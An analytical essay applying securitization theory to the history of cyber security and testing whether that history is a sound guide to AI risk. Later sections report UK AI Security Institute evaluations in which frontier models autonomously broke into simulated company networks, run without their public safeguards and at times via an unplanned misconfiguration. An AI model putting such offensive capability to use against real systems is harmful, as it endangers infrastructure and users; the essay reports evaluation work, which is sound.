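# Where the history of cyber securitization misleads as a guide to AI risk

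## Securitization theory and how computer security became national security

Securitization is the process by which political actors present an issue as a threat to survival and an audience accepts it as one, making measures outside the ordinary rules of politics possible. The term comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute whose best-known members are Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. They studied how people come to treat an issue as a matter of security and what measures those people then permit, leaving aside how dangerous the issue really is.

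The securitization of computer security began in the United States in the early 1990s. Officials, researchers and journalists have recently begun to describe artificial intelligence (AI) in similar terms, and commentators look to the cyber case as a guide to what may follow. They focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The warnings cover both misuse, which is harm done by people who use an AI system for hostile ends, and misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend.

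### The theory and its vocabulary

In the 1990s a number of scholars wanted to widen the study of security beyond the military defence of the state, to poverty, human rights and the environment. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, the Copenhagen scholars worried that the word "security" brings in the state and can set off responses that escape legal and political control. Students of international politics already knew a version of this problem as the security dilemma, in which one state arms to feel safer, its neighbours cannot tell whether the arms are for defence and take precautions of their own, and everyone ends up less safe. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde therefore still defined security issues as questions of survival, but allowed that these can arise in five sectors: military,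 political, economic, societal and environmental.

They borrowed the idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something instead of describing something, from the philosopher J. L. Austin. The 1998 book's examples, quoted in E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, are betting, promising and naming a ship. Declaring something a threat to survival is also a speech act, because it changes how people handle the issue. Road traffic kills many more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet most societies take road deaths as given and have treated terrorism as an emergency since September 2001.

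Terrorism also illustrates the parts of the theory. Governments were the securitizing actors, the people or bodies that present an issue as a threat to survival. The referent object, the thing the actor claims is in danger and has a right to survive, was the state and the society around it. Voters and legislators were the audience, whose acceptance the actor needs. The exceptional measures that followed included suspending civil rights, running large surveillance programmes and fighting long wars.

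A minister who declares an emergency has made only a securitizing move. It becomes a securitization when the relevant audience, which may be the general public or a small circle of officials and business leaders, accepts it. Buzan and Wæver include this acceptance in their definition, which according to Stritzel (2007) makes securitization a successful speech act. It is less clear how much success is required. The 1998 book gives two standards on a single page, and the difference between them matters a good deal for cyber. Under one, the audience must tolerate breaches of rules that it would otherwise expect everyone to obey. The other requires only a shared understanding of an existential threat, strong enough to have "substantial political effects".

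The book also places public issues on a range from non-politicized to politicized to securitized. The state leaves a non-politicized issue alone and nobody debates it. A politicized issue belongs to ordinary policy, where governments make decisions, spend money and answer their critics. Once an issue is securitized, officials handle it quickly and in ways that may violate normal legal and social rules. Lene Hansen, of the University of Copenhagen, and Helen Nissenbaum, of New York University, brought cyber into the theory in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009). They argued that virtually every public matter is subject to some regulation, so the non-politicized category would be empty. They redefined it to hold issues that attract little political or media attention and that specialists regulate by consensual, technical means. Computer security before the 1990s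 fits that description fairly well.

Desecuritization moves an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary political debate. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde considered it the best outcome in the long run. Some critics disagree, at least about climate change, which they think is so serious that governments won't find the necessary resources unless it is securitized.

### From *Computers at Risk* to the National Strategy

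Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde saw no need for a cyber sector in 1998. They noted that the Pentagon had tried to present hacking as a potential catastrophe for critical infrastructure, the power, transport and communication systems a country depends on, but judged that the attempt had "no cascading effects on other security issues". Hansen and Nissenbaum replied in 2009 that governments had since built institutions around cyber threats and that digital technology had become part of military planning, commerce and state censorship, so nobody could plausibly treat cyber security as separate from other security issues.

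Computer security incidents occurred before anyone spoke of them as a matter of national security. In 1988 the Morris Worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, reached computers at Purdue University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and NASA. It led to the first conviction under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to Olteanu's *The Copenhagen School's widening security theory in relation to cybersecurity* (2024). The criminal courts handled the case, so it remained within ordinary politics in the Copenhagen School's sense.

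The change in language came from computer scientists. In 1991 the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, an advisory board of the US National Research Council, published *Computers at Risk*, which contains one of the earliest uses of the term "cyber security". Much of the report is sober. The board defined security as the protection of data and systems against unwanted disclosure, modification or destruction, and included office procedures and staff in the problem. But it also warned that a future terrorist might do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". Although no major attack had yet happened, the board saw reason to think that "our luck will soon run out", and it regretted that few people outside the profession had ever experienced a computer security incident. Hansen and Nissenbaum recognise two common claims of securitizing speech in the report, that disaster is near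 unless someone acts and that the audience is too complacent to see it.

They describe cyber security as computer security plus securitization. Most computer scientists worked on writing programs with few serious bugs and building systems that outsiders would find hard to penetrate, work that doesn't call for emergency powers. Securitization links the network to something people will mobilise to defend. A network is a weak referent object on its own, but its failure becomes a political matter because the economy, the society or the state might fail with it.

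The early literature covered accidents as well as attacks. In the mid-1990s Richard Hundley and Robert Anderson wrote of "cyberspace safety", meaning the unintended hazards that arise from computers' own unpredictability. Engineers cannot eliminate such faults entirely, and Hansen and Nissenbaum consider them a permanent source of insecurity. But public discussion that decade focused on enemies. American politicians, companies and journalists spoke of "weapons of mass disruption" and of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", after the Japanese surprise attack on the US fleet in 1941.

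President Clinton set up the Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection in 1996. The following spring, a team from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, prepared to pose as an enemy, attack the government's own military networks and simulate attacks on civilian infrastructure. Senior defence officials had authorised the exercise, but much of their department did not know about it. The team could use only off-the-shelf equipment, according to Hackcurio's *They now know that the horse is out of the barn*. After September 2001, cyber security gained a prominent place in the new Department of Homeland Security, and in February 2003 the Bush administration issued the *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace*. It opens by claiming that threats in cyberspace "have risen dramatically" in the past few years. The administration conceded that no large-scale attack had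 taken place, but argued that this was no reason for confidence because attack tools were spreading and their users were getting better.

Hansen and Nissenbaum take this series of institutions as evidence that the securitization succeeded. They are right by the looser standard of 1998, because the political effects were substantial, but the American case is weak by the stricter standard. Governments routinely set up commissions and write strategies, and in the 2003 strategy the US government expressly promised that federal agencies would not intrude into homes, small businesses or universities to make networks secure. The surveillance and data-mining that began after September 2001 broke more clearly with earlier practice, but the government justified them by the war on terror rather than by the need to secure networks. Countries such as China and Myanmar probably provide better examples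 of broken rules, because their governments have restricted internet access in the name of national culture and the safety of the regime. Hansen and Nissenbaum mention these cases and admit that their mostly American material gives the analysis a Western bias.

### Three forms of cyber securitization

Other security fields also have alarming speeches and new agencies. Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that cyber security is distinct because it combines three ways of speaking, which they call grammars.

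Hansen and Nissenbaum took the term hypersecuritization from Buzan, who used it for a tendency to exaggerate threats and answer them with excessive countermeasures. They deliberately dropped the exaggeration, because calling a threat exaggerated means claiming to know its true size. In their usage, hypersecuritization works through scenarios of sudden disaster that cascades from one system to the next and has not yet happened. Their example is "The Day After... in Cyberspace II", a 1996 exercise at RAND, an American research institute. In its scenario, Russians electronically looted American and European banks, viruses wrecked finances and crashed planes and trains, power failed at airbases, cash machines and news broadcasts went wrong, and someone manipulated the stock market.

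A scenario like this describes a disaster without precedent. Cold War planners also reasoned about a war that had not happened, but they could use Hiroshima and Nagasaki to judge what it would mean. Cyber had no founding disaster, so speakers invoked Pearl Harbor. The warnings are therefore open to the charge of hype, but they are also hard to dismiss, because nobody can show that the disaster could not happen, and the larger the imagined loss, the riskier it is to ignore. Later writers have not always kept to the neutral definition of hypersecuritization. Lacy and Prince, in *Securitization and the Global Politics of Cybersecurity*, describe it as a realm in which there is a danger of exaggerated threats and excessive responses, which brings back Buzan's original meaning. Anyone who uses the word should say which sense they mean, because Buzan's sense already assumes that the threat is exaggerated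 and the response excessive.

In everyday security practices, officials and companies appeal to experiences that ordinary people have had, both to win their cooperation and to make the larger threat scenarios believable. The US Federal Trade Commission's OnGuard Online site, for instance, warned users of file-sharing programs that they might download a virus, open a breach in their security or face legal trouble. Officials treat users as both partners in defence and liabilities, since a careless owner's computer can be used to attack others. FBI officials even suggested licensing computer owners like drivers. Hansen and Nissenbaum add that the looting of Western banks sounds much less fanciful to someone whose own credit card number has been stolen. They find no close parallel in the nuclear case, where the threat was the obliteration of everyday life.

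Technification presents an issue as one that only technical experts can judge, and so as politically neutral. In its 2003 strategy, for example, the administration gave warnings but also held out the prospect of computer systems as dependable as electricity or water, as though only engineering work remained. But computer scientists themselves insisted that some insecurity is inherent in such systems. Military and commercial secrecy, and the difficulty of the subject, left most of the public unable to argue. Experts could therefore act as securitizing actors while seeming to stand apart from politics.

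Desecuritization reopens an issue to political dispute, whereas technification closes it further. The two are easy to confuse because both make debate less heated. Hansen and Nissenbaum therefore describe cyber as making a double move out of politics, into security and into expertise. They note that environmental security also depends on experts, but there the public expects to know more, and repeated disputes over the evidence have led people to see some of the experts as political actors. They present this as a difference in social position that could change over time, and do not claim that computing is inherently more technical than climate science.

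### Estonia in 2007

The 2007 attacks on Estonia tested the American vocabulary abroad. That April, the Estonian authorities decided to move a Soviet war memorial from a park in Tallinn to a military graveyard. Much of the ethnic Russian minority saw this as a threat to its place in the country, and demonstrations ended with 1,300 arrests, 100 injuries and one death. The conflict spread online. Attackers used distributed denial of service, flooding web sites with traffic from many machines at once, to bring down the sites of the president, parliament, government agencies, news media and the two largest banks.

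Estonia's defence minister called the attacks a national security situation, and the chairman of its cyber-defence committee described them as a kind of terrorism. *The New York Times* wrote of the first real war in cyberspace. But the most important audience was Estonia's NATO allies, who accepted the claim only in part. Estonian ministers wanted the attacks to count as an assault on the country's sovereignty, which would have brought in Article 5, the alliance's mutual defence clause. NATO did not treat them as one. Nobody could trace the attacks to an official Russian source, since the traffic came from some fifty countries, much of it from machines whose owners did not know they were involved. The *Daily Mail* also observed that "in Estonia no one died", and the attackers had not touched electricity, energy or traffic systems.

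Even so, NATO, the European Union and the Pentagon sent teams of specialists to Estonia, and over the following year NATO adopted a policy on cyber defence, created an authority to manage it and backed a research centre in Tallinn. Hansen and Nissenbaum call the result a partial success. They attribute the success to fifteen years of warnings, because the attacks resembled part of a scenario the allies already knew and made that scenario seem more likely. Calling the attacks terrorism also helped, but it left the grievances of Russian Estonians out of the government's account.

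Later accounts have exaggerated the event. Olteanu writes that the campaign completely shut down the entire government's infrastructure, but the press reports from the time that Hansen and Nissenbaum collected describe disabled and defaced websites, and one bank that closed its online services for about an hour. Incidents since then have come closer to earlier forecasts of digital disaster. Lacy and Prince cite the hacking of Ukrainian power grids and the theft from the central bank of Bangladesh, though cyber-war sceptics such as Thomas Rid continued to object to the larger claims. Lacy and Prince also cite the use of hacking and social media to influence the 2016 US presidential election, which the earlier forecasts had not included.

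### Whether cyber is a sector of its own

Mihai Olteanu, of Romania's National Defence University, accepts that governments have securitized cyber threats but denies that this makes cyber a sixth sector of security. Governments have also securitized terrorism, founding agencies and writing strategies for it, yet nobody proposes a terrorism sector. On his reading of the 1998 book, a sector needs its own referent objects and actors, and he finds neither in cyber. Classified networks belong to military and political security, and internet banking belongs to economic security. The ministers, banks and parties that call for their protection are already actors in the older sectors. He argues that officials in Estonia spoke less about cyberspace than about a familiar enemy, Russia, using a new weapon.

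States do sometimes quarrel in cyberspace while their relations elsewhere carry on. Western governments, for example, accuse China of constant intrusions, yet trade with China has continued to grow. Olteanu grants that this might point to a separate field of conflict, but thinks the case is unproven until someone shows what the intrusions were for, since they could simply be military or political espionage. Buzan himself said in a 2018 interview that there is "absolutely nothing set in stone about sectors" and that one could argue the question either way.

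Hansen and Nissenbaum also say that a network matters only through its links to the state, society or the economy, which is most of what Olteanu wants to establish. They disagree with him about what defines a sector. Olteanu requires separate objects and actors, while Hansen and Nissenbaum think a distinctive way of tying shared objects together is enough. Estonia is the only case where the dispute concerns facts, and the evidence tends to count against Olteanu. If the referent threat had been Russia, the securitizing move would have failed, because NATO and the EU distanced themselves from the accusation. They did accept the need to defend networks. The number of sectors matters little for how people now use the cyber precedent, since both sides agree that the securitization took place.

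### Humanity as a referent object, and threats against risks

Most securitizing actors, like Estonia's ministers, speak for a state. In national securitization, the referent object is the state or nation, usually threatened by a rival. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, give two reasons why most securitization has happened at this middle level, between the individual and the international system. States and similar groups easily construct one another as threats, and claims made on behalf of single individuals or the whole international system struggle to find an audience. They added the term macrosecuritization for securitization above the level of single states, where the referent object can be humanity. A macrosecuritization can bring many national securitizations together under a common danger. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization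 of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that it can also lose out to them when competition between states undermines the coordination that the common danger requires.

Scholars also distinguish the politics of threats from the politics of risks, independently of scale. Writers on risk had suggested that governments were making exceptional measures permanent and applying them to dangers that were hypothetical and less than existential. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, replied that the politics of risk has its own logic, which the theory should keep separate from securitization proper. Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2024) treat the two as types of securitization, threat-oriented and risk-oriented, and ask which has emerged in how three European countries adapt to climate change. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt this scheme roughly as follows.

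| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers describe | A direct danger to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that governments can measure and adjust |
| What they call for | Defence against the danger | Better governance and more resilience | The best trade-off with other goods |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution and safety margins | Compromise |

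Officials can discuss a power grid in terms of threat, risk or ordinary politics. An official who says that a hostile state is about to switch it off is describing a threat. One who says that somebody might exploit the utilities' old software is describing a risk, and one who weighs the cost of new software against the cost of new pylons is doing ordinary politics. American cyber policy up to 2003 mixed threat and risk. Warnings about terrorists at keyboards and an electronic Pearl Harbor described threats, but the measures in the National Strategy, in which the government asked owners to secure their own part of the network, look much more like precautions against risk. This may be why the American case does so poorly on the stricter test of rule-breaking. Hansen and Nissenbaum noticed a kinship between their catastrophe scenarios and the sociology of risk, but left it in a footnote on the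 grounds that policy makers and academics mostly talked of security.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the scheme to twenty-five American texts and statements on AI from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. They found both threat-based and risk-based language in the government documents. Two texts contained no securitizing language. The technical organizations mostly wrote about a danger to humanity.

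## What the cyber precedent is said to teach about AI

Commentators draw three lessons about AI from the history of cyber security, often in the same article. They expect that warnings of catastrophe will prove exaggerated, that military and intelligence bodies will take charge of the technology, and that experts will settle questions that belong in public debate. Each lesson is a separate argument by analogy, so one can be wrong even if the others are right.

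### Three arguments from one history

The inflation lesson is that people exaggerated cyber catastrophe, so warnings of AI catastrophe are probably exaggerated too.

1. Since the early 1990s, officials and experts have warned of a cyber catastrophe.
2. More than thirty years later, no such catastrophe has happened.
3. The warnings went wrong because people extrapolated from a technology they had little experience of.
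4. People who warn of AI catastrophe extrapolate in the same way.
5. Therefore their warnings are probably exaggerated as well.

The state-control lesson concerns the bodies that take charge once an issue counts as national security.

1. When a government treats a technology as a matter of national security, its military and intelligence bodies gain authority over it.
2. These bodies want to break into other people's systems as well as protect their own, so they have reasons to keep some systems weak.
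3. In cyber security they acted on those reasons, and ordinary users became less secure.
4. A government that treats AI as national security will give authority to the same bodies, with the same aims.
5. Therefore a security framing of AI is likely to leave everyone less secure.

American encryption policy is good evidence for this argument. In a RAND study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) describes how the National Security Agency tried and failed in the 1970s to stop public funding of cryptography research. For the next two decades the US government classed encryption as a munition and blocked exports of strong products unless they reserved a key for the authorities. Motivated users, who may have been the people the agencies worried about, got strong encryption anyway. But the controls slowed its adoption inside the United States, and engineers built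 a weak "export-grade" option into common standards. As late as 2023, researchers were finding vulnerabilities linked to that practice in a radio standard that public safety organizations use.

The expertise lesson turns Hansen and Nissenbaum's account of technification into a forecast.

1. In cyber security, technical difficulty and secrecy led most people to defer to experts.
2. This deference closed off disputes about whom to protect and at what cost.
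3. AI is at least as difficult a subject, and its developers also keep secrets.
4. Therefore, once AI counts as a security issue, expert authority will shield it from political dispute too.

### Which differences matter

Listing differences, the usual reply to an analogy, proves little, because any two things differ in countless ways and most of the differences have no bearing on the conclusion. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons, and judge the differences more significant. Since the counts are equal, their judgment depends on which items matter, and that depends on what one wants to infer.

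The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains Mary Hesse's view that the known similarities between two cases must be causally connected to any further feature we carry over from the old case to the new one. She added that an analogy fails once somebody shows that the new case lacks the essential properties or causal relations of the old one. For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid. Hesse thought this analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

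It is hard to say which properties are essential. Boxes differ from rectangles in many basic ways, yet the fact that a square encloses the most area of any rectangle with a given perimeter is a decent reason to guess that a cube encloses the most volume of any box with a given surface area. Paul Bartha therefore starts from the particular argument. Whoever makes the argument must first state the connection that holds in the familiar case, which identifies the features the argument relies on. A critic can then look for a "critical disanalogy", which is one of those features that the new case lacks.

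Bartha allows the connection to be a correlation as well as a cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electrical fluid of the laboratory, and guessed that lightning would also be attracted by pointed metal, as the fluid was. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this attraction, only that they went together in the fluid. Nobody can argue that way from cyber security, because a single history cannot establish a correlation. Its lessons for AI have to rest on an account of why things turned out as they did. A difference between cyber and AI therefore defeats a lesson only if the feature that differs helped to produce the cyber outcome.

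Lawyers reason in much the same way about precedents. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill from ginger beer with a dead snail in the bottle, partly because she had had no chance to inspect it. Another court later extended the principle to engineers whose careless repairs made a lift collapse. The differences between lifts and ginger beer had nothing to do with why the manufacturer was liable. But a workman hurt by a defective crane lost his case because he had been able to examine it and knew about the defects.

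AI has been adopted much faster than the internet was. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months, whereas few people were online when the first forecasts of cyber war appeared. This difference does not weaken the lesson about threat inflation, because slow adoption explains neither the alarm about cyber war nor the absence of the catastrophe. The alarm continued after internet use had become common, and the catastrophe still did not arrive.

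Sophisticated cyberattacks used to require people with rare expertise and a good deal of time. If the shortage of such people helped prevent a catastrophe, an AI model that supplies the expertise removes one of the reasons no catastrophe occurred, which is the fact the inflation lesson depends on. The lesson may still hold, because the other reasons could be enough to prevent one.

A difference between two cases can also strengthen an argument by analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which made it less like Antarctica but a better candidate for life.

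### What reviews of other AI analogies found

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy their governance, and because they differ from one another. He finds no perfect analogue among them. Which one applies depends especially on how dangerous AI turns out to be, how much it costs to develop, and whether it depends on physical things that governments can control. Nuclear governance is a useful model if AI is dangerous, expensive and tied to controllable hardware. If AI poses little risk, the Internet is a better guide. He uses encryption to warn that if AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, governments would be tempted to control software and would probably fail.

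Vermeer's treatment of genetic engineering comes closest to the causal test. He identifies what made the precedent work and then checks whether AI has it, which is more informative than asking how alike biology and computing are. Biologists observed a voluntary moratorium on some experiments in the 1970s, and Vermeer attributes their success to a small research community that agreed on the risks. AI researchers have no such agreement. A moratorium on AI development proposed in 2023 failed almost at once, and even many of the people who had signed the proposal ignored it.

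He also rates the Internet as the only one of the four technologies without serious security or safety risks, at least when its governance took shape, before anyone foresaw much danger to critical infrastructure. The warnings about an electronic Pearl Harbor concerned what people later connected to it. Anyone who appeals to "the cyber precedent" therefore has to say which part of this history they mean.

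Hatz (2025) is more sympathetic to loose analogies in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works. The works name many differences between AI and nuclear technology: AI is software, it develops quickly, private companies lead it, outsiders find it hard to monitor, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. But Hatz finds that researchers use the analogy for purposes that do not require close similarity. Some borrow concepts, as in the proposal for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which adapts the nuclear idea of mutual assured destruction. Some revive bold ideas, such as proposals from the 1940s for international control of atomic energy. Others look for mistakes to avoid. The Soviet Union rejected one of the 1940s proposals, the Baruch Plan, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and an AI plan that locked in one country's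 lead could fail for the same reason.

Hatz is right about these uses, but they do not support the inflation lesson. To treat the history of encryption as a caution, an official only needs to believe that the same mistake is possible. But forecasting that warnings about AI are *probably* exaggerated requires the causes of the earlier outcome to be present again. Hatz also cites two historians of nuclear control who complained that they had only one case to learn from, a problem that also applies to cyber.

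### Premature securitization

Tom Johansmeyer made the inflation argument at length in *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He believes that AI is following cyber war into "premature securitisation", in which people fear the unknown and extrapolate far beyond verifiable evidence. He sees the hyperbole itself as the threat because it could lead governments to rely on deterrence and escalate needlessly, a mistake he thinks they have already made with cyber. He adds that it competes for attention with Russia, food security and natural disasters. He recommends some desecuritization of AI within cyber security.

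Johansmeyer's history begins in 1993, when the RAND analysts John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt announced that cyber war was coming. He says their idea went largely unchallenged for nearly twenty years. Then Thomas Rid replied that cyber war had never happened, was not happening and was unlikely to happen. Erik Gartzke added that a cyber war would break out only if a foreign power had decided it could stand up to the conventional military strength of the United States. The fear persisted. The British government has since called cyber war "a daily reality", although Russia's cyber operations against Ukraine have produced disappointing results. Johansmeyer also quotes James Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, who says that, as analysis, the idea of cyber catastrophe is "entirely imaginary".

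Johansmeyer's main evidence about AI is the language of the warnings, which, like the warnings about cyber war, are full of words such as "could", "may" and "possibility". He infers that people have too little experience to go on. That may well have been true in early 2025. But every statement about the future is conditional, so sound forecasts will contain these words as well as inflated ones. His own warning, that securitizing AI "could even lead to unnecessary escalation", contains one too. Thin evidence is a reason to be uncertain in both directions, not to conclude that a danger is small.

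His examples also mix different warnings. He reports that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called the potential misuse of AI a "risk of extinction", and he treats this as alarm about cyber security. The one-sentence statement that prominent scientists signed, as Klyman and Piliero quote it, compares "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war, and mentions neither misuse nor cyber attacks. Rid and Gartzke were also answering a fairly narrow claim. They argued that states would not fight wars through computer networks, which leaves open whether criminals might cause a disaster and has no direct bearing on extinction.

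The general argument also has a gap, because the lack of a catastrophe does not show that the warnings were exaggerated. Governments responded to the warnings with new agencies and defences. We would expect no catastrophe if the warnings were wrong, but also if they were right and people acted on them. Hansen and Nissenbaum left exaggeration out of their definition of hypersecuritization for a related reason.

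Konstantinos Komaitis, a former senior director at the Internet Society, accepts much of the same history but disagrees about the present. In *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age* (2026), he says that governments often overstated cyber risks to justify keeping data inside their borders, regulating platforms and supervising networks more closely, but that they may now "genuinely have something to fear". He argues that AI weakens three assumptions on which much of the Internet rests: that attackers lack expertise, that finding and using a flaw is expensive, and that humans make the decisions during an attack. As evidence, he cites Google's disclosure of what appears to be one of the first documented cases of hackers using AI to find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw.

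Komaitis still opposes centralized state control. Attacks cross borders and flaws spread through shared systems, so he favours common standards, open research and cooperation between governments and companies. He therefore rejects the inflation lesson for AI but keeps something close to the state-control lesson. These positions are consistent because a government's response to a real danger can still make people less safe.

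Komaitis and Gartzke also give different reasons why the great cyber attack never came. Gartzke argues that states held back because they would have to expect a military response if they attacked the United States. Making attacks easier doesn't change that. Komaitis argues that attackers lacked skill, which AI supplies. Both are probably right about different attackers. Major states have long had skilled people and reason to hold back, while criminals and small groups have lacked expertise and have less to lose from retaliation. The result of the causal test is therefore mixed, and how much AI changes the risk depends partly on what current models can do without expert help.

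### What the AI Security Institute measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. In some tests, AISI gives a model short security exercises, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. No model could complete the expert-level exercises until April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, completed 73 per cent of them.

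To track progress, AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, this was 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The task length would grow almost threefold a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

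These numbers are less certain than they look. Human experts had timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and AISI relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks had become too easy to measure it properly. AISI also capped how much text a model could process on each task, which understated what the models could do. Still, the trend did not depend on any single model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one was left out. Data on software tasks from METR, an independent research organization, implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

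Cyber ranges are a more realistic test. A range is a simulated company network that the model must break into or take over by linking many steps together.

| Range | Network | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small and weakly defended; 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts in April, 6 of 10 with a newer version; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small and undefended | Newer Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
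| Zero Energy | Hardened, with no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

The early ranges were easy targets. The network in the April test had no active defenders or defensive software, as Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* pointed out, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, with help from a security company and advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken in without human help, by routes nobody had planned. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

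Even this result has important limits, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of them. The models ran without the safeguards that public versions carry. A misconfigured router let them pose as machines inside the network and skip part of the intended attack. AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for login details because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no real users, and the models needed only to recover one administrator's password data. Most importantly, the range had automated protection but no team, human or AI, to notice the intrusion and respond. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. He also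 noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Supporters of the inflation lesson expect experts to overestimate what a new technology can do, whereas AISI, a specialist body, underestimated it. One mistaken forecast does not show that experts generally underestimate new technology, but it makes it harder to assume that they overestimate it.

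### Attacks, catastrophe and extinction

Warnings about AI and cyber security often conflate three claims: that attackers are increasingly using AI, that AI will cause a national catastrophe, and that AI could cause human extinction. The history of cyber security is relevant to each claim in a very different way.

People can directly observe the growth of AI-enabled attacks, so they have little need of a precedent. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget identifies the British victim as the Department for Work and Pensions, some of whose online services were down for days. A handful of incidents does not establish a rate, and AISI measures what models can do in tests, not what criminals do with them. Still, it is reasonable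 to infer growth from rising capability and confirmed use. Nothing in the cyber record contradicts that inference, because the sceptics of cyber war never denied that ordinary attacks were common.

The record matters most for the claim about a national catastrophe, such as a long failure of power and payments across a country, because that claim concerns the same kind of event and the same infrastructure as the warnings of the 1990s. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe had been the same every year since 1993. At 10 per cent a year, the probability of thirty-three years without one would be about 3 per cent, so the record is strong evidence against a figure that high. At 2 per cent a year, the probability would be about one half, so the record is hardly evidence against that figure. A 2 per cent annual chance still amounts to an 18 per cent chance over a decade.

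Shorter periods without a catastrophe are very weak evidence that the risk is low. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, mentions sceptics who observed that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. Even if the risk were 10 per cent a year, two months would pass without a catastrophe about 98 per cent of the time.

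The calculation for thirty-three years also assumes that conditions stayed the same, and the relevant differences affect that assumption. Skilled attackers were scarce, states showed restraint, and defenders could notice attacks and recover, and at least these three things probably helped prevent catastrophe. AISI's results are good evidence that skill is becoming less scarce, at least for anyone who can use a capable model without its safeguards. The results don't measure the restraint of states, and they don't show how well defenders would cope, because the ranges had no people defending them. Johansmeyer expects AI to help defenders, and quotes an official of the US Army's cyber command who thinks it may shift the advantage to them. Komaitis describes Project Glasswing, in which AI systems have found flaws that had reportedly gone unnoticed in critical infrastructure for decades, but notes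 that attackers can use the same abilities.

The lesson about threat inflation therefore applies less strongly to an AI-enabled national catastrophe than it did to cyber alone. Anyone who claims that such a catastrophe is likely within a few years still has to explain why defence and restraint, which have worked so far, would fail. But the absence of a catastrophe since 1993 is not enough to dismiss the claim without an explanation of why losing one of the old limits makes no difference.

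People can estimate how often ordinary disasters happen by counting them, but they can't do this for human extinction, which could happen only once and would leave nobody to count it. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived so far, whatever the risk has been. Survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though not necessarily worthless. Someone who has walked a hundred steps into an unmarked field without injury has some reason to think it contains few mines, even though he could not have made that observation if he had been killed.

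That reasoning works only if the steps were taken inside the field. Warnings of extinction mostly concern AI systems more capable than any that existed during the history of cyber security, so a year without such systems doesn't test those warnings. The years since 1993 provide evidence about attacks by people using ordinary software, but almost none about what would happen if much more capable systems pursued their own goals. This would be true even if extinction could happen more than once.

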